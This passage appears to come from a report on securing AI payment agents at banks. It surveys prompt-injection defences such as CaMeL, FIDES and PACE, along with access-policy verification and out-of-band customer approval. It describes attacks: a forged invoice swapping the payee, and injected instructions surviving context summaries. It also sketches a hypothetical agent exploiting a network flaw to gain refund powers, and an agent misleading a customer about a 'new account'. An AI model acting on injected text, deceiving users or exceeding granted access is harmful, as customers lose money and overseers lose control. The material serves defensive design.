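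(*L*(*r*) ∨ *F*(*r*)) ∧ ¬*N*(*r*),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The auditor adds two conditions, that the caller is the assistant and that the action is on the bank's list of transfer commands, and gives the whole formula to a program called an SMT solver. The solver either finds a request that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists. Here it would return something like "assistant, create refund, £20". If the bank then forbids AI agents every command on the list, the solver can prove that no such request remains.

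AWS has checked its customers' access rules this way for years, using a tool called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes the tool. Some customers had searched their rules for suspicious patterns, which misses how rules combine, and others had tried to list all possible requests, but there were too many. Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

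But checking one policy at a time can give the wrong answer when one part of an organisation delegates access to another. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two accounts. The owner of a photo store grants access to another company's whole account, and that company's administrator passes the access on to a role called Ace. Ace can then read the photos, although the owner's policy doesn't name it. At the invented bank, the payment service might accept requests from "the operations department", while the department's own settings determine which programs belong to it. An auditor who reads only the payment service's policy will not find the workflow named there, even if it has access.

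Barnett and colleagues built a tool that analyses such policies together. Amazon's security staff use it to list everyone who can reach highly sensitive data, including payment records. The tool takes a median of 182 milliseconds to answer a question, so a bank with a comparable tool could repeat its checks after every change instead of waiting for an annual review.

These proofs are about a logical model of the access rules, so the model has to match the software that enforces the rules. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the real AWS engine on about 1,500 cases and found no disagreement. They also found two cases that the official documentation did not cover, which is a good reason to build the graph from live settings instead of manuals. By then AWS had also replaced its authorisation engine with a formally verified one, after more than a quadrillion tests, as Rungta (2024)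 reported.

AWS also designed a policy language, Cedar, to make this kind of analysis easier. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that the language denies every request by default, that a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule permitting it, and that rule order makes no difference. Its translation into logic is sound and complete: if the analysis finds no dangerous request, none exists, and any dangerous request it reports is real. In their experiments, an analysis took 75 milliseconds on average. They proved the main properties of the language with a proof assistant, but used random testing to check that the working software matches the proved design. *SymCert* adds machine-checked proofs that five of the analyses AWS runs on Cedar policies are correct.

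Banks can now buy policy checks for agents from AWS, which made them generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against Cedar policies before it reaches the tool. If a policy would always refuse a tool, the gateway also leaves that tool off the list given to the model. Policy analysis can show whether an edited policy allows more than the old version. In AWS's example, an added condition looks like a restriction but lets more orders through because it narrows an exception.

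The gateway is a reference monitor only for calls that pass through it. If the assistant's software can also contact the refund system directly, the policies do not apply to those calls, so the bank still needs network separation. Cedar also evaluates each request without considering the agent's earlier actions, whereas *Tether*'s rules can depend on them. This limitation matters little for an assistant that should never pay.

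A third limitation is that a policy can pass AWS's checks and still permit refunds that the bank meant to forbid. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in plain English, has a language model translate it into Cedar, and checks the result for contradictions and for rules that allow everything. *AutoCedar* (2026) addresses this limitation by checking model-written policies against a list of requirements that people have reviewed. For the read-only assistant, one requirement should be that no command on the transfer list is ever allowed.

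Even a perfect policy check does not replace the graph. In the path through the ticket queue, the assistant is permitted to open a ticket and the workflow is permitted to request a refund, so the assistant can cause a refund without requesting one. The solver establishes which arrows exist in the graph, and the bank then has to follow them from one system to the next.

### Arrows missing from the graph

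One weakness of this approach is that a bank's permission records are seldom complete. Old programs contain passwords that nobody has listed, departments share credentials, and some rules exist only in code. The bank can reduce this problem by working backwards from the payment service. If that service refuses every caller that is not on its list, the list must be complete. The bank then checks who can instruct each of those callers, and continues until it reaches either the assistant or systems that no customer input can affect. In the example, this search leads from the payment service through the refund system and the workflow to the old ticket queue, and finds the same path without a map of the whole bank.

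The backward search works only as far as each system along the path identifies its callers and rejects unknown ones. If several programs share a credential, the bank has to assume that any of them may be calling. The bank can partly check the graph against logs, because a logged call with no matching arrow proves that the graph is incomplete.

Once the graph includes the support staff who read the assistant's new queue, a path to the payment service reappears: assistant → new queue → support staff → refund system → payment service. A policy on tool calls cannot remove this path, because the harm comes from the text of the ticket. *NOMOS* (2026), for example, turns written policies into checks on agents' tool calls but explicitly leaves out rules about what an agent may say.

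The bank can prevent the assistant's tickets from leading to refunds by sending them only to staff who cannot issue refunds. This fails if those staff simply forward the tickets to colleagues who can. If such routing is impractical, the bank can at least make the tickets less persuasive. A ticket that reads "customer is owed £500" looks like a finding by the bank's own system. A form that quotes the customer's words, labels them as the customer's, and takes all amounts from the ledger gives a clerk less reason to believe a false claim. With this weaker measure, the bank should claim only that no message can cause a transfer through software alone.

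A capable model may exploit a software flaw to gain access that nobody granted, which is the hardest objection to this approach. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that flaws create paths around the intended rules, and that penetration exercises on many different systems had all ended with users gaining unauthorised access. A person had to find the flaw then, but an AI agent may now be able to find it. The EFR warns that such systems, when used by attackers, can exploit technical weaknesses more effectively than traditional threats.

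Suppose the invented bank tries out a more capable agent that can also run code on a test network. The engineers believe the network has no link to the live systems, but a configuration error has left one connection open. While looking for a missing record, the agent finds the connection, exploits a flaw in the refund system at the other end, and gains the power to issue refunds, although the bank's graph has no arrow for any of these steps.

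The read-only assistant could not easily do the same, because it cannot run code or open network connections and so has far fewer ways to exploit a flaw. That is another reason to limit its tools. But the bank should not assume that any agent will use only the access its designers intended.

The bank can account for software flaws by adding arrows for them. It assumes that an attacker fully controls one system, adds an arrow for every connection that system's network position allows, and repeats the calculation. Suppose the old and new ticket queues run on the same software. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that software could move a ticket from the new queue to the old one, which would reopen the path to the refund system. The bank's repair therefore depends on the ticket software having no such flaw, a dependency nobody intended when they separated the queues.

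Running the queues on separate systems would remove that dependence, and so would the single-use refund tokens. With the tokens, a forged ticket could still reach the workflow, but the refund system would reject the workflow's request because it would have no token. No such change protects against a flaw in the payment service itself, so the code that decides which callers to accept should be as small as Anderson wanted.

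## Separating instructions from data in agents that can pay

The payment assistant has to prepare payments and read invoices from strangers, so the bank cannot protect it by blocking its access to either.

Hostile text in an invoice can change which actions the agent takes, for example by adding a second payment. It can also change the details of a payment the customer did request, for example by giving a false account number. Since 2023, researchers have designed agents in which a stranger's text cannot add an action, provided the software works as intended. These designs can also establish that an account number came from a stranger, but not that it is wrong.

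### Keeping strangers' text away from the model that plans

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs both models and carries data between them.

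At the invented bank, a customer might ask about an odd one-cent payment. The agent would then work as follows:

1. The controller passes the question to the privileged model, which requests the latest transactions.
2. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name, such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for an explanation of $VAR1. The controller sends the transactions to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
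4. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller inserts the answer when it displays the reply.

If the payment reference contains an order to empty the account, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for doing so. The customer may still read a false explanation. Willison makes one exception to the separation by allowing the controller to pass on an answer, such as "refund" or "purchase", that it can check against a fixed list, because such an answer cannot contain new instructions.

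Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets a stranger's text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats everything the user types as trusted. A stranger's message therefore has the customer's authority if the customer pastes it into the chat, as does anything typed by a thief holding the customer's unlocked phone.

The two-model pattern is one of six described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The table applies them to the invented bank.

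| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile invoice could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the model, but the model cannot read invoices either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the payee or the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Pass itself off as a genuine invoice |
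| Two models | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted data | Change the payee or the amount |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the payee or the amount |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Whatever it could do before, since this pattern targets hostile text in the user's message |

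The patterns that would let the assistant pay an invoice all leave the values in the payment open to manipulation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. Malicious instructions in a calendar entry cannot make the assistant send an extra email, but they can change what the email says.

### Tracking where each value came from

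Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, its 2025 system, to protect values as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw it addresses in the two-model pattern. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can write in the notes may get it to return a different one. The privileged model never reads the address, so it cannot detect the substitution.

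In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Before every tool call, it checks a policy, such as one that allows emails only to trusted addresses. An address extracted from an untrusted document is untrusted, so the interpreter stops the call, and the system can ask the user to approve the call.

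This is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and blocks labelled data from sensitive actions. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, makes the labels explicit. In the simplest case there are two, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The symbol ⊔ combines them:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

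Anything computed from several inputs is therefore untrusted if any one of them is. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to call a tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of the values in the call. A strict policy for payments allows the call only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

A second set of labels records who may read each piece of data. These labels help prevent leaks but are not relevant to transfers.

The label of the decision causes the most trouble because, in an ordinary agent, reading a single payment reference makes every later decision untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both avoid this with a version of the two-model pattern. CaMeL plans from the user's request alone. FIDES hides only the untrusted fields and lets the planning model read the rest, so the model can choose its next step after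 each result. If that step depends on something hidden, FIDES can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to, for example, yes or no.

### An invoice with a false account number

Suppose a customer of the invented bank attaches a plumber's invoice for £40 and writes "pay the attached invoice". A thief has broken into the plumber's email and changed the account number on the invoice from one ending in 2048 to one ending in 9317. The thief has also added an instruction in tiny print for payment agents to send £500 to the new account.

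The controller stores the attachment as INVOICE without showing it to the privileged model. That model has read only the request, and writes this program:

```
payee  = ask_quarantined("Find the payee's account number", INVOICE)
amount = ask_quarantined("Find the amount due", INVOICE)
prepare_payment(payee, amount)
```

The interpreter then attaches these labels:

| Item | Content | Label | Reason |
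|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Pay the attached invoice" | Trusted | It came from the customer's logged-in session |
| Decision to prepare one payment | Last line of the program | Trusted | The model made it from the request alone |
| INVOICE | The whole document, including the tiny print | Untrusted | Someone else wrote it |
| payee | Account ending 9317 | Untrusted | It came from INVOICE |
| amount | £40 | Untrusted | It came from INVOICE |

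The thief's instruction in the tiny print cannot add a second payment, because the program contains only one. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but the worst it can do is return a wrong account number or amount.

The false account number still reaches the payment tool, where the interpreter combines the labels (T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U) and the strict policy blocks the call. With this policy alone, the assistant could never pay an invoice, so the customer has to endorse the two values first.

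So the software creates a draft that it cannot release, and shows the customer a screen with £40, the full account number, and a note that both came from the attachment. Ordinary software builds this screen, because a model that had read the invoice might describe the payment falsely. The software can also look up the plumber in the customer's saved payees and add that the saved account ends in 2048. The thief can prevent that match by changing the name on the invoice too, but then the screen shows a payee the customer has never paid. If the customer approves, the amount and account number become trusted for this one payment, so a customer who doesn't notice the wrong account will send the thief £40 even though every label was correct.

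The bank can reduce how much the customer has to check, for example by letting the quarantined model choose only among the customer's saved payees. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that a choice among *n* options gives an attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence. With eight saved payees, that limit is three bits, which is enough to select the wrong payee but not to introduce the attacker's account. FIDES can apply the same idea automatically by recording the type of each answer in the answer's label, so that a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. But the number of bits does not measure harm, so a bank should not endorse a yes that releases a £40,000 payment merely because the answer is short.

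### What the protection achieved and what it cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks and attacks. Its banking part has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The table shows the share of these tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Model | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, 2025 | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
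| FIDES, 2025 | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| FIDES, 2025 | o1 | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| CaMeL, rerun in 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, rerun in 2026 | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Randori, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Always on | 75.0% |

The first three rows come from Costa and colleagues and the others from Garby and colleagues. The 2025 results used models that are now old, and o1 already did better than GPT-4o. But better models can raise the FIDES figures only by a limited amount, because the right sequence of steps is independent of what the data contain in only 56% of the banking tasks, and FIDES with o1 completed about that share. Many of the other tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

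Across AgentDojo's four simulated settings, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with the checks off and none with them on. The extra security leaves some tasks unfinished. It also takes more time and computing, because every question to the quarantined model adds a step. Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make this efficient.

The zero is weaker evidence for a bank than it looks. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real bank cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use. Their policy for sending money also checked the label of the decision but not the labels of the values. In the invoice example the decision is trusted, so that policy would have let the false account number through. A bank that adopts FIDES should use the strict policy for payees and expect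 it to block more tasks than the table shows.

Garby and colleagues found that every attack on CaMeL failed in the runs that finished with the checks on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

A high blocking rate can also come mostly from easy cases. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain, so separating planning from reading was generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 tested whether the agent could handle malicious values in a step it was going to take anyway.

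A plan made in advance also has to be narrow. In one of the CaMeL runs without checks, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could select any tool without changing the plan.

The same researchers built Randori, an agent whose planning model may write endorsements into its program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, although with only 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The planning model had endorsed the file's contents in advance, and the attack failed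 in the runs where the researchers disallowed endorsement. CaMeL's developers had found the same kind of case in their tests and placed it outside what their system defends against. The false invoice is also a case of this kind, which is a good reason for the invented bank to let only the customer endorse a new payee.

### Someone has to choose the labels

Labelling data as trusted or untrusted protects an agent only if the labels are right. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The payment references were untrusted and hidden, but the amounts and dates counted as trusted. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, and the policy allowed this. Anyone who sends a customer money chooses the amount, so a bank that labelled incoming amounts as trusted would let strangers influence the agent through the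 amounts they send.

The bank therefore has to ask who could have chosen the content of each field. But if it labels too much as untrusted, the assistant can do little without approval, and customers who constantly get approval requests start to accept them all. Willison considers the need to write policies a serious weakness of CaMeL, and admits to not having fully mastered AWS's permission rules after two decades working on application security. At a bank, specialists rather than customers would write the policies, but they would still have to revise them whenever a tool or data field changed.

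Labels can also spread through error messages, which designers may not expect. If a program fails halfway, its error message may contain untrusted data, and a model that reads the message to correct the program is then working from untrusted input. CaMeL censors these messages, which reduces the risk but does not guarantee safety. Randori first corrects its programs on invented data and uses the real account only once they work.

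### How labels get lost

A label marking data as untrusted stops working if the software drops it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into longer text. At the bank, an account number could lose its label when a program inserted it into a sentence such as "Pay £40 to…".

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three connected agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database that contained a hostile instruction. The second correctly treated the result as untrusted, but included a summary of it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The paper's remedy is to send instructions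 and untrusted data through separate channels. On its benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL alone, and none with the separate channels added. The invented bank's support agent will need the same separation if it ever passes requests to the payment assistant.

Long conversations create another gap. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can process, the software often replaces the older part with a model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, all of which the software inserted as if the user had written them.

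This defeats any system that derives an agent's permissions from the user's messages. The researchers tested one such system, Progent, on a banking agent. The user asked about spending in March, and the agent read a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocked the transfer because the question gave no permission for one. The later summary listed the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent then derived a permission for exactly that transfer. The researchers had set Progent to derive new permissions for each request. Progent's own integrations derive them once per session, which avoids this failure, but the agent then completed only 12% of later tasks instead of 68%.

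Plain data was even harder to catch than instructions. In another test, the user had given the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice listed a different account but contained no instructions. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When one model wrote the permissions from a leading model's summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. When another model wrote them from the summary, the figure was 59%. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to that account.

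Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot solve this. Take any check that reads only text, with no record of who wrote which part. Let *p* be the chance that it accepts a value from a genuine record and *q* the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

*p* − *q* ≤ *d*,

where *d* measures how different genuine and forged texts are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. If the thief copies the format of real notices perfectly, *d* is 0, and the check accepts forgeries as often as genuine notices.

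Their solution attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and preserves the message's exact wording when the conversation is summarized. The agent still reads the summary, but permissions come only from the tagged messages. If one is missing, altered or out of order, the system permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action was completed. The method protects an account number that the customer typed, but not one that the customer told the agent to take from an invoice, unless the bank can authenticate the invoice's sender.

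The agent's saved notes need similar care, because the agent may read them months later without their labels. The bank can store each label beside its note in the database. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a database that marks everything users and agents write as unsanitised until it passes some validation, and withholds unsanitised rows from the agent. Removing that mark endorses the data, and the endorsement is only as reliable as the validation, since a check of an account number's format would also accept a thief's account.

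### Checking again just before the payment

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement, makes two checks immediately before each tool call runs, when the software has the exact payee and amount and can still stop the call. The first traces where the values in the call came from and looks for a path from untrusted data to a harmful effect. It cuts any such path, by blocking the call if necessary. The second compares the call's effects with permissions compiled from the authenticated request. These permissions can limit the purpose, values, budget and time, and nothing a model writes can widen them.

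In tests on eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points, far less than the strict checks in CaMeL and FIDES did. But Li and colleagues' full guarantee applies to a different version from the one they tested. The guaranteed version never restores a path that the first check has cut, whereas the tested version can restore a blocked call if the second check approves it, and can repair a call without checking the result again. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the bank runs before relying on the test results or the guarantee.

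Most of the security gain came from the second check, which suits payments well when the customer is specific. If the customer writes "pay £40 to the account ending 2048", software can compare the agent's tool call with the request and reject an account ending in 9317. "Pay the attached invoice" gives no account or amount to check against, so the customer still has to approve both.

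## Approval given outside the conversation

A customer's approval protects an invoice payment only if the model cannot give the approval, alter the payment afterwards, or control what the customer sees when approving. The payment service therefore has to show the customer the draft payment and check the response without going through the model.

Requiring approval outside the conversation rules out some convenient designs, such as asking for it in the chat. If the payment assistant asks "Shall I pay £40?" and the customer types "yes", the answer reaches the bank's systems through the model. A model that has processed an invoice containing malicious instructions may pass on an approval that the customer never gave. Spoken agreement has the same defect if the agent interprets it.

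### One approval for one payment

The EU has required dynamic linking since 2019. The rule is Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. Strong customer authentication means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a particular phone and a fingerprint. When a bank applies it to a payment, four things must be true:

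- The customer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the customer originally agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Banks can build this in several ways. In one, the customer's phone and the payment service share a secret key *k* that the agent cannot reach. When the customer approves, the phone computes

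*c* = MAC(*k*, payee account ‖ amount ‖ draft number),

where ‖ joins the values together and MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The payment service repeats the calculation on the draft it is about to pay and compares the results. If someone has changed the account from the one ending in 2048 to the one ending in 9317 since the approval, the two values differ and the service refuses. The draft number stops one approval from releasing two payments. With an expiry time added, this enforces the matching rule.

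The rule is looser for batches, where the code must be specific to the total and the payees but not to each payee's share. If a customer approves £40 for the plumber and £900 for the landlord, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. The invented bank should therefore bind each amount to its payee.

Some payments can be exempt from strong customer authentication, such as small payments and those to payees on the customer's trusted list. If a payment assistant's draft qualified for an exemption, it could go out without approval, so the bank should switch off the exemptions for anything an agent has drafted. The regulation already requires audits of authentication measures, and the auditors can check this setting directly.

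### What the EU's new regulation would change

The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December and could still reject or amend the text with an absolute majority of its members, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most provisions would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If it is published in the first quarter of 2027, they would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

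The matching rule cannot detect that an agent has raised a payment limit, but a provision in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) addresses this weakness. Under the text, which negotiators agreed in April, customers can set their own spending limits and banks cannot change them unilaterally. If a customer requests an increase remotely, the bank must notify them of the request immediately, and the increase takes effect only after four hours. If hostile text caused an agent to request the increase, the customer would have those four hours to notice, unless they had opted out of the delay.

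### Whose account is it?

Dynamic linking ensures that the money goes to the account the customer approved, but not that the account belongs to the plumber. Banks use payee-name checks for that. Before the customer approves, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number match, nearly match or don't match, and tells the customer the result. The Paypers reports that banks in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and that banks elsewhere in the EU must do so by 9 July 2027. The new regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029.

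The name check returns a mismatch if the thief changes only the account number on the plumber's invoice. But if the thief also changes the name and the assistant copies both, the check compares the thief's name with the thief's account and reports a match. The name check therefore does not replace the comparison with the customer's saved payees.

If the payee's name doesn't match the account, the bank warns the customer, who may still go ahead. Under the Council of the EU's text, a bank must suspend a payment when it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, but the result of the name check alone is not enough. The bank must refund the customer if it fails to perform the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result.

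### Valid transactions and separated duties

Banks had rules for dividing payment duties among staff long before they had AI agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry mainly about fraud and error, and that bookkeepers had developed two defences against them. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which accounts can be changed only through procedures that keep them consistent, such as entering each debit with a matching credit. The second is separation of duty. If one person orders goods, a second records their arrival and a third authorises the payment, none of them acting alone can pay for goods that never arrived.

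At the invented bank, the payment service is the procedure that keeps the accounts consistent, so the assistant must have no other way to change a draft's status or a balance. The assistant drafts a payment, the customer approves it and the service releases it. No customer approves refunds, so one clerk can propose a refund and another can approve it. Clark and Wilson also separated the people who certify a procedure from those who use it, so an engineer who can alter the confirmation screen should not be able to release payments.

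Separation of duty assumes that the parties do not conspire, but agents can fail together without conspiring. If a second agent checks the first one's draft, and both run on the same model and read the same invoice, a sentence that misleads one may well mislead the other. A second approval adds little unless the approver uses different evidence, such as the original payment in the ledger.

An auditor should also confirm that the payment software itself enforces dual approval. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), any two-signature requirement on an account does not apply to electronic transfers. So even if a company requires two directors to sign each cheque, either director may be able to send money online alone.

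### Who writes the confirmation screen

Letting the model write the confirmation screen is the easiest way to build one, but it defeats the control. Suppose the false invoice leads the model to draft a £40 payment to the account ending in 9317 and to describe it as "£40 to your plumber, account ending 2048". The customer reads the description and touches the fingerprint sensor. The phone computes the code from the real draft, the payment service confirms that the code matches the draft, and the thief gets £40. The log contains an authorisation with the same payee and amount as the transfer, so it doesn't show that the customer agreed to a different payment.

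Article 5 of the EU rule also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information displayed to the payer throughout authentication. The bank should therefore generate the payment assistant's screen from the same stored draft that the code covers and keep a record of what it displayed.

| On the screen | Where it should come from | What a screen written by the model could conceal |
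|---|---|---|
| Full account number of the payee | The stored draft | A substituted account |
| Name of the payee | The name check or the customer's saved payees | An account in someone else's name |
| Amount and currency | The stored draft | £400 presented as £40 |
| Account that pays | The stored draft | A payment out of savings |
| Date and any repetition | The stored draft | A standing order presented as a single payment |
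| Whether the customer has paid this account before | The ledger | A new payee presented as a familiar one |
| Origin of the account number | The labels kept outside the model | A number taken from a stranger's document |
| Fraud warnings | The fraud-screening system | A warning left out or explained away |

Even when the approval screen is accurate, the assistant can influence how the customer reads it. The assistant might write, "Your plumber has changed banks, so you'll see a new account number." The customer then expects a new number and approves when the screen shows 9317. The payment service can reduce this risk by opening the screen outside the chat and adding its own warning whenever the account is new, but the customer may still believe the assistant's explanation.

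### How well people check

The best evidence on this kind of approval comes from *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (AlZomai and colleagues, 2008), in which volunteers made payments at a simulated bank. Each volunteer received a text message with the destination account and a code to enter if the details were right. The researchers sometimes substituted another account. About a fifth of these attacks succeeded when at least five digits differed, and about three-fifths when only one did. The first figure is the better guide to real fraud, because a thief can seldom obtain an account number one digit away from the intended one. Real customers may be more careful than the volunteers, who weren't risking their own money, but they may also be in more of a hurry.

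A warning's design affects how people respond to it. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), measured reactions to more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users continued past about a third. The study did not involve an AI agent, so a bank would have to measure how people respond to its own approval screen, for example by showing consenting customers fake draft transfers that cannot be paid.

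Habit makes the problem worse. If one draft in 10,000 contains a thief's account, a customer who approves 50 drafts a year will see a false one every 200 years on average. Meanwhile, the customer learns that reading the screen is a waste of time. A bank can ask for closer attention only if it asks rarely, so it might use a short confirmation for saved payees and a slower one for new payees.

Volume is the main difficulty for staff. A clerk who has to review 600 drafts in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. The clerk will be tempted to read only the agent's summary, but a model that has read hostile text may leave out what matters. If the bank provides a summary, it should put the original document and the ledger entries beside it and count how often clerks open them. An approval rate of 99.9% may mean that nearly all the drafts were good or that nobody was reading them.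 The bank can tell which by inserting known bad drafts and counting how many the clerks reject.

### Singapore's proposed checkpoints

Some firms want to decide automatically which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, published a proposal for this together with banks and technology companies. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its four components.

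For a £40 payment at the invented bank, the process would begin with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The first component checks that the request comes from a registered agent. The second supplies the rules that apply, including the bank's policies, the law and any mandate from the customer. The third applies those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, auto-execute or observe. The fourth adds each decision to a log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed.

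SAFR is close to a reference monitor if the agent cannot bypass it. Its protection depends on the rules the bank loads and on where the facts in the record come from. If the agent supplies the reason and the evidence, hostile text can influence both. The bank should therefore take the payee and amount from the stored draft. It should let a payment execute automatically only under a mandate that the customer has approved separately and that fixes the payee, the maximum amount and the period.

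According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments, with agents carrying out routine transactions within set mandates. This shows that firms can use SAFR, but not how many wrongful payments it stops. SAFR is an industry proposal, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. An auditor can therefore compare a bank's design with SAFR, but cannot fault the bank for choosing a different one.

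### When the customer brings the agent

The agents discussed so far belong to the bank, which can decide what they may do. A customer can instead give a banking password to an outside assistant, such as Meta's Muse, which then logs in as the customer. The National Law Review (2026) notes that such an agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, built some working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish the agents' activity from his.

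Approval outside the conversation can work if it requires something the agent does not have, such as the customer's fingerprint on a separate phone. It fails if the agent controls the phone or can read the codes sent to it. The agent then both proposes and approves the payment, and the bank receives a valid code that matches the payment's amount and payee.

In October 2026 four large US firms responded to the spread of these agents. Three blocked them, and Wells Fargo changed its terms instead.

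| Firm | What it did | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said on 13 October that outside agents may not log in with customers' credentials | Reading some data through open banking providers, which share data with the customer's consent |
| Charles Schwab | Said on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents | Read-only connections, still in development |
| Citigroup | Said on 16 October that outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited reading through approved providers |
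| Wells Fargo | Wrote new terms, in force from 24 November, without a general block | Use of outside agents at the customer's own risk |

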